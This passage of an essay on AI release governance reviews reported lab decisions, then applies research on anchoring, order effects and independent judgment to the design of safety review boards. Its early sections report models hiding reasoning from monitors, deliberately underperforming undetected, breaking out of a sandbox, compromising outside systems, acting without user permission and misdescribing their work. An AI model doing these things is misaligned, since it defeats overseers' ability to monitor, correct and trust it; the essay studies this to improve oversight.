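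Governments have also begun to influence these decisions. In June 2026 OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 after a request from the Trump administration, and customers needed US government clearance to use it (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). The company scheduled the wider launch for July 9 (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). Such a delay reveals little about the company's own review, because its safety staff may have been ready to release the model or may have wanted to hold it anyway.

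### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

The Astra case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published its reasoning at several points before releasing the model on September 3, 2026. Earlier that summer, the company had paused an internal deployment of another model, built for long-running tasks. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI explained that limited use by its own staff had exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It used those failures to design new tests. Reviewers could act on this late evidence because only a few people had the model.

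On the night of August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

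OpenAI had already halted some training after its agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

When OpenAI published *Path to Astra* on September 1, it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that it had seen those flaws in training, so they built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

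The evidence on safeguards was harder to judge. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of whether the models would attack nearby security systems when they could not solve the assigned task, Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. A reviewer could reasonably be encouraged by the improvement or worried by the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse. Other safeguards, such as automatic filters and monitoring, should catch some of those requests, so the decision depended on how likely several safeguards were to fail together.

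OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards met its "sufficiently minimize" standard, but did not name the people who made this judgment or publish the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). By its own account, it announced this conclusion while its internal testers were still carrying out a new wave of attacks. It published the results of further testing at launch two days later. If those results had been bad, the company would have had to retract a public statement as well as delay a product.

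OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed at launch that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The company's monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and Astra was better at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI gave more weight to Astra's better behaviour in ordinary tests, because the evasion had appeared mostly when testers asked for it. That reading is defensible, but good behaviour in tests is less reassuring when a model can hide its intentions.

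OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem six days after the release. On September 9 it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how some of the tests related to the model's training, and to warn that the model might not be reliable in every setting even if no failures had been observed. On September 22 it corrected the scores from a health test that staff had set up wrongly. These corrections might not have changed the decision, but they raise the question of whether the people who approved the release had the same caveats when they read the results.

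All the named criticism of the release came from outside the company. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, thought the lack of insight into Astra's reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face", according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI replied that Astra did not reason in a hidden layer but wrote its reasoning out less often, which the company had not intended. The Information reported that Astra's design kept some of its reasoning out of ordinary language, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accused the publication of causing undue alarm (Fortune, 2026). If anyone on the SAG shared Von Arx's concern, OpenAI has not disclosed it.

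### The halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day, as Ray noted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for delaying GPT-6.1 in an interview with the Journal, which Reece (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model did not always describe its work accurately to users.

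The comparison with GPT-6 Astra gave reviewers a clear standard, since a new model that behaves worse than the one already on sale is hard to defend. But the standard is only as good as the older model, and it would be less useful for a model that did better on some tests and worse on others. The comparison also does not show how dangerous GPT-6.1 Astra was. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, supported the decision but pointed out that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

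*OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers, which suggests that staff objections reached the people who could act on them. But it is unclear from the public accounts who made the decision, whether the researchers went through the SAG, or whether anyone argued for releasing the model with restrictions. Altman did not mention the cancelled model at the company's developer conference the next day. OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

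### Staff disagreement and Anthropic's pause

The widest account of internal disagreement is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on November 24, 2026. It draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. They described arguments over whether to stop releasing the most advanced models to the public and keep them for internal use, and over whether to train new ones at all. Opinions differed on whether the problems of control could be fixed. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people who knew the models feared that executives would put profit first.

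The article is good evidence of serious disagreement at both companies. It draws on two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story like this, and their concerns fit what OpenAI had published about monitoring Astra. It is weak evidence about how the companies' reviewers handle that disagreement, because Mills does not report whether any of the sources took part in a formal review, or what share of staff agree with them. People who are content with a company's decisions also have less reason to call a reporter.

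In their replies, the companies did not deny the disagreement. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Asked about keeping models in-house, an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and noted that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The Hugging Face incident showed that an internal model can indeed take harmful actions.

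Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. In February Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause training. In August it had concluded that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Little is public about why the company changed its position, or whether the staff who spoke to reporters had any influence.

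### Late reviews, launch dates and leaked dissent

The test in India is the clearest known case of a company skipping a review. Late reviews are more common. Companies have published a system card months after launch and announced a safety conclusion while testers were still working. To prevent skipped reviews, someone needs the power to block a launch. Late reviews call for a rule that the review file must be complete before anyone announces a conclusion.

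The accounts of GPT-4o, OpenAI's open-weight model and GPT-6.1 Astra all include a launch date set in advance. OpenAI kept to the date for GPT-4o and abandoned it for the other two, so a planned date does not determine the outcome, though it may still affect how reviewers read the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to give a date for GPT-6 Astra even two days before release. The company's reviewers therefore faced no public deadline, though they may have had a private one.

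Disagreement among reviewers is the hardest thing to trace, because outsiders learn of it almost entirely through leaks, interviews with former staff and the memories of people who fell out with each other. Anthropic's account of Opus 4 is a partial exception because it records that one team criticised another's work. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the halt of GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that there needs to be a way to determine how companies make such decisions. No company has published its reviewers' individual estimates, the order in which they spoke, or how many were for and against for any of these releases.

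## What members read first: anchoring and the order of evidence

If a review file opens with a recommendation to release or a page of good scores, that opening can move a member's estimate further than it should. Because everyone reads the same file, it can move all the estimates in the same direction, and averaging them cannot correct the shared error.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of later estimates to be pulled toward a number or option seen first. In the best-known experiment, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100 in front of participants. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number they got, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65.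 Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People also anchor on their own unfinished work. In the same article, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Their median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there. A busy reviewer might similarly extrapolate from the first pages of a long file.

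Anchoring has held up when other laboratories tested it again, unlike some well-known findings in psychology. For the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. To test anchoring, they showed people a number that was clearly too high or too low, rather than spinning a wheel, and then asked them to estimate one of four quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest or the number of babies born each day in the United States. The anchor had a significant effect on all four questions in every sample. The gap between the high and low groups ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

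The anchors were extreme and many participants would not have known the answers, which favoured a large effect. The effect was smallest for the distance from San Francisco to New York. Klein and colleagues suggest that differences in knowledge may explain why the anchors shifted estimates more in some samples than in others. A safety specialist knows far more about a model than most people know about Everest, but nobody knows the chance that its safeguards will fail within six months.

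### Experts and useful advice

Experience does not seem to protect people from anchoring. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, asked experienced legal professionals to choose a sentence after considering a sentencing demand. In one study the demand came from an irrelevant source, in another participants were told it had been picked at random, and in a third they set it themselves by throwing dice. The sentences moved towards the demand in all three studies, and participants with more expertise were no less susceptible.

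*Anchoring effect* describes a related experiment by the same researchers, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months, even though a computer science student had made both demands. The 22-month difference in the anchor therefore changed the sentences by a little over a third as much. The wheel of fortune had almost exactly the same proportional effect (a 55-point difference in the anchor changed estimates by 20 points). The match is probably a coincidence, but it gives no sign that the judges resisted the anchor better than ordinary participants did.

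One likely explanation for anchoring is that when people consider whether a number could be right, they think of facts that fit it. A judge considering a 34-month sentence will notice what makes the crime serious. A reviewer who has just read that the risk is low may notice the tests the model passed.

A staff recommendation differs from a dice throw in one important way, which is that it contains information. The people who ran the tests may know things that the board does not, so members should move towards their view to some extent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a standard way to measure this movement, called the weight of advice:

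weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a member puts the chance of serious failure at 8%, reads a staff estimate of 3% and moves to 4%. The weight given to the staff estimate is (4 − 8) ÷ (3 − 8), or 0.8, meaning the member moved 80% of the way towards it. That could be a sensible response to a good analysis or plain anchoring, and the board cannot tell which from this figure alone. But if members moved 80% of the way towards every staff estimate, including the poor ones, the board would have reason to worry. The board can calculate the weight only if members record their own estimates before they see the staff estimate.

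### The same evidence in two orders

An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by the sequence in which evidence or opinions arrive. Under the standard rules of probability, the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) describes how people depart from this when they revise an estimate after each new item. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give a simple version:

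C(k) = C(k−1) + w(k) × [s(k) − R]

Here C(k−1) is the person's estimate before item k, and C(k) is the estimate after it. The item's strength, s(k), is positive if the item supports the claim and negative if it counts against it. R is a reference point, which this version sets to zero. The weight w(k) is the room the estimate has to move, which is C(k−1) for evidence that lowers the estimate and 1 − C(k−1) for evidence that raises it.

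Suppose a board member initially puts the chance of serious failure at 10%. One test shows that the filters catch most attempts at misuse, which counts as evidence of strength −0.5. In another, testers find a way around the filters, which counts as evidence of strength +0.1.

| Order | After the first result | After the second result |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring, then worrying | 10% − (0.5 × 10%) = 5% | 5% + (0.1 × 95%) = 14.5% |
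| Worrying, then reassuring | 10% + (0.1 × 90%) = 19% | 19% − (0.5 × 19%) = 9.5% |

If the board holds any AI model with more than a 10% chance of serious failure, this member would hold the model after reading the test results in one order and release it after reading them in the other. The result read last has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. The reassuring test lowers the member's estimate by 5 points when it is 10% and by 9.5 points when it is 19%. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes how, in this model of belief updating, the same contrary evidence reduces a belief more when the current belief is higher.

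In this version of the model, when the two results conflict, the gap between the two final estimates equals the product of the results' strengths, ignoring their signs (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5 points), whatever the starting estimate. The gap is therefore largest when both results are strong. If both results point the same way, order makes no difference.

Doctors have shown a similar pattern. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes an experiment by Bergus and colleagues (1998), in which 315 physicians estimated the chance that a patient had an infection. Their initial estimate was 67%. Those who read the history and physical examination first raised it to 78%, then lowered it to 51% after reading the laboratory results. Those who read the laboratory results first lowered it to 44%, then raised it to 59% after reading the history and examination. With each item's strength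 calculated from the group that read it first, the formula predicts a final estimate of 51% for the first group, which is almost exactly right, and 63% for the second, which is four points too high.

Training may not do much to reduce order effects. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency effects when evidence conflicted, even after training meant to help participants. The effects were larger when the conflicting items were further apart, as the model predicts. The model also attracted interest in accounting because, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) points out, auditors collect evidence piece by piece. Later results with auditors have been mixed.

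Early evidence sometimes has the greater influence instead. *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians* argues that this primacy effect is more common in decisions and has a better-developed theory behind it, partly because people's first assessment anchors their later judgments. The formula above describes people who update after every item, but board members who read a whole file before forming an estimate may behave differently. A company therefore cannot fix the problem by putting the most important document first or last.

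### The anchors in a release review

Most research on anchoring comes from trivia questions, courtrooms and clinics. No one knows how strongly anchoring affects release decisions, but a typical review contains at least five possible anchors.

The drafting team's recommendation is the most obvious anchor. Members who first read an argument for release, like the one Microsoft requires, will read the evidence with that conclusion in mind.

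The previous model's risk rating is harder to deal with because it is often the best starting point available. A new model that resembles its predecessor probably poses similar risks. But members may adjust too little when the model has a new ability. If each rating starts from the last one, an early mistake can also persist through several generations.

Anchoring experiments that use numbers apply only loosely to an announced launch date or a rival's release, because neither is an estimate of risk. Both can still make release seem like the default and delay seem to need justification. A launch date gives members no information about whether the model is safe, though a rival's release may help them judge how much risk one more model would add.

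The headline score may be the hardest anchor to resist because it looks objective. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They judged a face more similar if they believed facial recognition software had given it a high score, although the scores were random. A release review's scores are not random, but a member who sees a high refusal rate may still give it too much weight relative to the monitoring results.

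Members can also anchor on the scores for separate risks. Tversky and Kahneman found that people anchor on the probability of a single event when they estimate the chance that at least one of several will happen, and so underestimate how likely complex systems are to fail. If a file lists ten independent ways a model could cause serious harm and gives each a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is about 18%, but a reader who sees "2%" ten times may estimate a much lower figure. Staff can avoid this by calculating the combined risk and stating how far the separate risks depend on one another.

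### Holding back the recommendation and arguing against it

The most direct remedy is to keep the recommendation out of the file until each member has written down a judgment. This should work better than telling members to ignore the recommendation, since the legal professionals who knew a demand was random still moved their judgments towards it. Members can still read the recommendation afterwards and change their minds.

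Hiding an anchor works only if members don't already know it. They may have heard the launch date from colleagues, and the product lead may have helped set it. When the board can't hide an anchor, it can ask members to spend a few minutes writing down reasons the anchor may be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this in 2000 with car experts who were valuing a used car. A suggested price influenced the experts less when they first had to think of arguments against it, though it still had some influence. This fits the explanation that anchors work by bringing supporting facts to mind.

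A release review has no market price to check a risk estimate against, so the question put to members needs careful wording. If the file rates the risk at 3% and members list only reasons it could be higher, the exercise may push them towards needless holds. Asking them why 3% could be too high as well as too low avoids this.

### Giving members different orders

A board can also give half its members the safeguard results first and the other half the successful attacks first. The order may still sway each member, but it won't sway them all in the same direction, so averaging their estimates can reduce its effect. In the example above, half the members would finish at 14.5% and half at 9.5%, for an average of 12%. This works whether early or late evidence has more influence, so the board doesn't need to know which to expect.

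Varying the reading order between members has limits. Some documents make sense only after others, and five documents can be arranged in 120 ways, far more than a board has members. Reversing the two main blocks of conflicting evidence for about half the members gives most of the benefit. But a board of seven can't divide evenly, and a difference between the two groups could easily come from the people rather than the order.

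### Sequential unmasking

Forensic laboratories have a more developed procedure for controlling what experts see. In linear sequential unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror helped to develop, a fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure limits the changes an examiner may later make to the first analysis and requires a record of them. Without these rules, the examiner might find features in a blurred print because the suspect's print has them.

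The FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official investigation had found that circular reasoning contributed to the error.

An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of expert judgment and sorts relevant information by three criteria. *Operation makalu air crash* applies them to identifying crash victims from their teeth:

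- **Biasing power:** examiners see the least suggestive information first, so they study a victim's teeth before learning that the missing person had a gap in the front ones.
- **Objectivity:** a photograph comes before a dentist's chart, which depends more on the person who filled it in.
- **Relevance:** records of fillings and crowns come before a history of gum disease.

In a release review, board members would read the test results before the staff's risk analysis, and the recommendation last. The criteria can conflict, since the risk analysis is both highly relevant and highly suggestive. A fingerprint examiner can decide whether two prints match without knowing anything else about the case. Board members have a broader task and eventually need most of the context, so for them the method mainly delays information and rarely excludes it.

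Staging also has a drawback, according to the belief-adjustment model. If members give a new probability after every document, they are updating step by step, which is how recency effects arise. An early answer can also become an anchor. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a study in which students playing jurors were influenced by their own tentative verdicts when they gave their final ones. Members could instead take notes on each result as they read, and give an overall probability only after seeing all the test evidence.

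### Could members misread the results without a summary?

Technical staff could reasonably object that this approach gives raw results to people who can't interpret them. For example, a policy lead who saw only GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on known software flaws would have had no reason to suspect, as OpenAI's staff did, that the model had seen those flaws in training. If members misread a result in the same way, they would share an error, just as they would if they had anchored on a recommendation.

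The board should hold back the staff's conclusions but share their explanations. Staff can write a method note covering what a test measures, how the testers ran it, what could have distorted the result and how much scores vary between runs. The note would leave out any advice on release and phrases such as "acceptably low". Members could also ask the testers factual questions before making a judgment, and every member would receive the answers. A member who still can't interpret a result could write that down and leave the estimate blank, which is more useful to the board than a guess.

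Explanation can't always be separated from conclusion, because choosing which weaknesses of a test to mention affects how readers see it. A colleague from outside the drafting team could check the notes for slant and would probably catch the obvious cases.

Readers also draw conclusions from what they think the drafters left out. Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game in which a contestant saw five sticks and showed one to a judge. In one version, the contestant won if the judge decided that the sticks averaged more than five inches. A six-inch stick is weak evidence for this claim. About two thirds of the 723 participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence, and the weak evidence lowered that group's average belief in the claim to 35, on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining third stayed at 50. Similarly, if a team that wants to launch presents only mildly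 reassuring tests, a suspicious board member may infer that the better tests failed, while a trusting member takes the results at face value. A complete list of the tests staff ran, including abandoned ones, would leave both members less to guess about.

### A review file in stages

A company could arrange the file as follows.

| Stage | What members read | What members do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The options, the definition of serious harm and the period the estimate covers | Settle what the question means |
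| 2 | All test results with method notes, including the previous model's results on the same tests; half the members start with the safeguards and half with the attacks | Take notes and ask the testers factual questions |
| 3 | Nothing new | Write a private first judgment |
| 4 | The staff's risk analysis, the previous model's rating and any comparison with rivals | Revise the estimate if persuaded, and record why |
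| 5 | The recommendation, the launch date and the costs of delay | Consider the options |

The previous model appears twice in the reading order because its test results are evidence, while its rating is a conclusion someone has already drawn. The launch date comes last because it affects the consequences of a delay but not how dangerous the new model is.

Members read about the same material as in an ordinary review, so the extra work falls mostly on staff. Staff have to finish the method notes before the review begins, and someone who did not draft the recommendation should control when each part goes out. If a result arrives late, like the one only the biosecurity specialist had seen in the invented case, that person can send it to every member with its own method note. Members can then revise their estimates and keep the originals on file.

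## Written judgments before the discussion

By the third stage of that reading order, members have seen the test results and method notes but not the staff's conclusions. Each member then writes a private first judgment, giving an estimate and the reasons for it, and submits it before hearing anyone else's. This gives the board a record of what each member thought before any information cascade could begin.

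### A form for first judgments

All members work from the same file and answer the same question, which the board has already worded precisely. The table shows a possible form, with the outside adviser's answers from the invented case of the seven reviewers. The adviser put the chance of serious failure at 20% without seeing the late test result.

| Item | The adviser's answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that the safeguards fail seriously within six months of release | 20% |
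| Main reasons, with page references | Testers got past the filters twice in the final week, using a method that takes no special skill (p. 14). Staff patched both gaps, but nobody has attacked the patched version (p. 15). |
| Weakest piece of evidence behind the estimate | The filters' 97% catch rate, because the testers wrote every request in English |
| Results that would change the estimate | A week of failed attacks on the patched filters would lower it to about 8%. Another successful method would raise it above 35%. |
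| Anything the member could not judge | How the model behaves during tasks that last several days |
| Views already heard from colleagues | The product lead mentioned the launch date on Monday |
| Date, time and version of the file | 4 March, 16:10, version 3 |

A numerical risk estimate is better than a phrase such as "low risk", which could mean 1% to one member and 10% to another. Having members name the weakest piece of evidence on a separate line lets staff compare their answers. If five of the seven members distrust the same test, staff know which one to repeat. Asking members which results would change their estimates shows whether more testing is worth a delay.

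The form deliberately has no box for "release" or "hold", because members have not yet read about the costs of delay, and someone who has written either one has a position to defend in the discussion.

In the invented case, the biosecurity specialist would cite the late test result on the form. Whoever collects the forms could then send the result to everyone, so no one would have to raise it in the meeting. This works only if the collector reads the reasons as well as the numbers.

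The person who controls when each part of the file goes out is the natural choice to collect the forms. This collector should have no vote and should not report to anyone responsible for the launch. The chair is a poor choice because a chair who reads the other members' opinions before writing their own can no longer judge independently. The collector opens all the forms together, when the last one arrives or when the deadline passes, and gives every member the full set at the same time. Members who miss the deadline can still submit a form if they haven't read the others.

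The nominal group technique, a meeting format, also starts with silent writing, but members write during the meeting. For a long technical file, writing beforehand makes more sense because members can still look things up.

### What seven opinions are worth

The usual statistical case for averaging opinions assumes that people's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, according to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. Board members are unlikely to meet that condition, and a formula gives how much accuracy their average loses as a result.

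Let s² be the variance of one member's error, n the number of members, and r the correlation between any two members' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Squaring the average error produces n terms for the members' own variances (s² each) and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs (rs² each), all divided by n². This simplifies to:

variance of the average = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

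If the judges' errors are independent, their correlation r is 0 and the variance of the average of n judgments is s² ÷ n, where s is each judge's typical error. A group with correlated errors is therefore as accurate as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Seven members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are as accurate as 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75, independent judges. If each member's typical error is 10 percentage points, the average's typical error is 7.6 points, compared with 3.8 points if their errors were independent.

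| Correlation between errors | Worth of 7 members | Worth of 14 members | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 14 | None |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, doubling the board to 14 members adds almost nothing, because a board of any size is equivalent to at most two independent judges. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 would make the original seven members equivalent to 2.5 independent judges. A company that wants better judgments from its board should therefore lower the correlation before adding members.

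A high correlation is hard to notice from inside the group because it looks like agreement. The expected variance among the members' estimates is s² × (1 − r). If the typical error (s) is 10 points, estimates will typically differ from the group's average by about 7 points when the correlation (r) is 0.5, but by only about 3 points when it is 0.9. The board with the higher correlation will feel surer of its answer, although its average is less accurate.

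The formula assumes that members are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, which no real board satisfies. It also leaves out any bias that all the members share, which adds error beyond the variance.

### Why colleagues make similar mistakes

Writing judgments privately stops members from copying one another, but it doesn't remove the errors that they share for other reasons.

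Board members can make the same mistake even when they write their judgments separately, most obviously because they rely on the same data. If a test overstates how well a model's safety filters work, it misleads everyone who relies on it. A board can reduce this problem by giving members some separate sources. For example, one member could read transcripts of attacks on the filters while another interviews the testers, and each would report their findings on the judgment form.

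Colleagues also have similar training. People who learned to assess risk at the same company may use the same list of possible attacks and miss the same attacks that aren't on it. Members from other fields, such as lawyers, help only if they form their own view of the evidence instead of adopting the security lead's estimate.

Shared incentives are harder to change. Staff who own stock in the company may all benefit from a launch, which could tilt every estimate in the same direction. A common goal can also make people more inclined to agree with one another. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tested this with students at New York University, who had to pick which of three lines matched another in length. The students sat behind partitions and saw lights that supposedly showed the other participants' answers.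 The experimenters controlled the lights, and on 24 of 36 trials they made the others all appear to give the same wrong answer. Students working for themselves made an average of 5.92 errors by following the others, while students whose group could win theatre tickets for accuracy made 12.47. Seven of the 15 students in the group condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the rest of the group, even though going along with the wrong answers made winning less likely.

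*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that rewarding people individually can also increase conformity, so it is not an obvious cure. Private forms protect against both effects because members can't see each other's answers. They don't protect against bias from a stake in the launch itself, so the board also needs some members without one.

Nobody has published the correlation for a safety review board, and the 0.5 above is only an illustration. A company could estimate its own board's correlation by asking members to forecast things that will soon be known, such as whether outside testers will break a new filter within a month. After a few dozen forecasts, staff could see how often members were wrong in the same direction.

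### Does seeing other people's estimates help?

If independence is so valuable, members might do better never to see one another's estimates. Experiments on this point in different directions.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student sat in a closed cubicle and answered every question five times. Between answers, students saw either the group's average, all 12 individual estimates, or nothing. The experimenters paid them for answers close to the truth, but not for agreement.

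When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved much closer together, but the group's collective estimate barely improved. The students also became more confident. The true answer tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so the range was a worse guide after the students shared their estimates than before.

The groups that saw the average improved slightly, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the questions. A few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average far above most people's answers. For the murder question, the average was 838 and the true number was 198. Most students had guessed too low, so seeing an inflated average moved their answers toward the truth.

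Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable result. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, a centralised network in which influence was concentrated, or a control group. They recorded each person's independent estimates of quantities such as the calories in food, then let people revise them. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones. Becker and colleagues conclude that under some general conditions, influence produces more accurate group judgments than independence does.

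The invented board's estimates show how both results are possible. The seven estimates average 10.4%, and the true chance is 25%. If every member moves halfway towards the average, the average stays at 10.4% and the spread halves, much as in the Zurich experiment. If only the five members with low estimates move halfway, the average rises to 12.5%. If only the specialist and the adviser do, it falls to 8.3%. Sharing estimates helps when the people furthest from the truth revise the most.

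*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) reconciles the conflicting findings by reanalysing four datasets covering 2,885 people. The effect of social influence depended on how centralised the influence was and how the first estimates were distributed. A meeting in which everyone listens to the chair is closer to a centralised network, so there is reason to be careful about who speaks first.

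The results of these experiments conflict on what should happen after people make a first estimate. They give no reason to skip that estimate, since both experiments collected it before showing anyone the others' answers. A board can do the same, then share the forms, discuss them and let members revise. It should keep the averages from before and after the discussion, and it should not treat growing agreement or confidence as evidence that members' judgments are becoming more accurate.

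The Zurich experiment differs from a board in an important way, because its participants saw numbers without reasons, while board members can tell one another facts. A member who moves from 5% to 25% after learning about a failed test is not merely conforming. The reasons on the form, and members' explanations for any revision, help to distinguish conformity from a response to new information.

### Rating the parts before the whole

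A member's overall probability can still come from a general impression formed early and then defended. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol as a remedy in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019). Decision-makers using the protocol complete a handful of separate ratings before they make an overall judgment.

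The idea comes from job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman found that interviewers' overall impressions of Israeli army recruits poorly predicted how the recruits later performed. He had interviewers score six traits separately instead, including punctuality and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old impressions. An intuitive rating was also useful if interviewers gave it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average predicted performance best.

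For a company considering an acquisition, the protocol works like this:

1. Before the analysis begins, the decision-makers choose the assessments that matter, such as expected cost savings or hidden liabilities.
2. Staff write a chapter on each and end it with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence favours or opposes the deal, ignoring how important the topic is.
3. The directors take the chapters in turn. They consider each rating individually and then as a group, and either accept or change it.
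4. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until all the ratings are on display, unless someone discovers a fact that would rule it out.
5. The directors discuss the whole decision and vote.

A safety review board could separately rate the model's dangerous capabilities, the safeguards' resistance to attack, the quality of the monitoring, the security of the model's weights, and how thoroughly staff tested all of these. Separate ratings would help when a model has excellent results in one area and doubtful results in another, as boards often find. A member impressed by the refusal rate would still have to rate the monitoring on its own evidence.

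A board should make one change to the protocol, which has directors read the staff's rating before forming their own. The staff's rating can act as an anchor, so the board should collect members' ratings on the first-judgment form before revealing the staff's. Rating each topic separately should not cause recency effects, since each rating concerns different evidence.

The evidence for the protocol is mostly indirect. Dozens of studies show that structured interviews work better than unstructured ones, but interviewers assess many similar candidates, while a release board sees a few models a year. Kahneman and his co-authors describe one venture capital firm that adopted the protocol's main features, but they concede that measuring the effects would take years. The firm's staff said that the system saved time and had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments, though they were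 judging their own new system.

The protocol's last step is also disputed. It leaves the final judgment to intuition, partly because executives dislike formulas. Neumann et al. (2021) cite research in which combining information with a fixed rule, instead of in someone's head, made predictions of human performance up to 50% more accurate. But a formula that averages a board's ratings could let good cybersecurity results offset a serious biological risk. For release decisions, it is safer to follow another of the protocol's recommendations: identify the make-or-break assessments and judge them first.

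### Deciding beforehand what would block a release

Private first judgments protect members from one another's opinions, but the board can still move its standard after seeing the results. To prevent this, before staff run the tests, members need to agree on what result would block the release. This is a form of pre-registration, which means recording and dating judgments or criteria before learning anything that could influence them.

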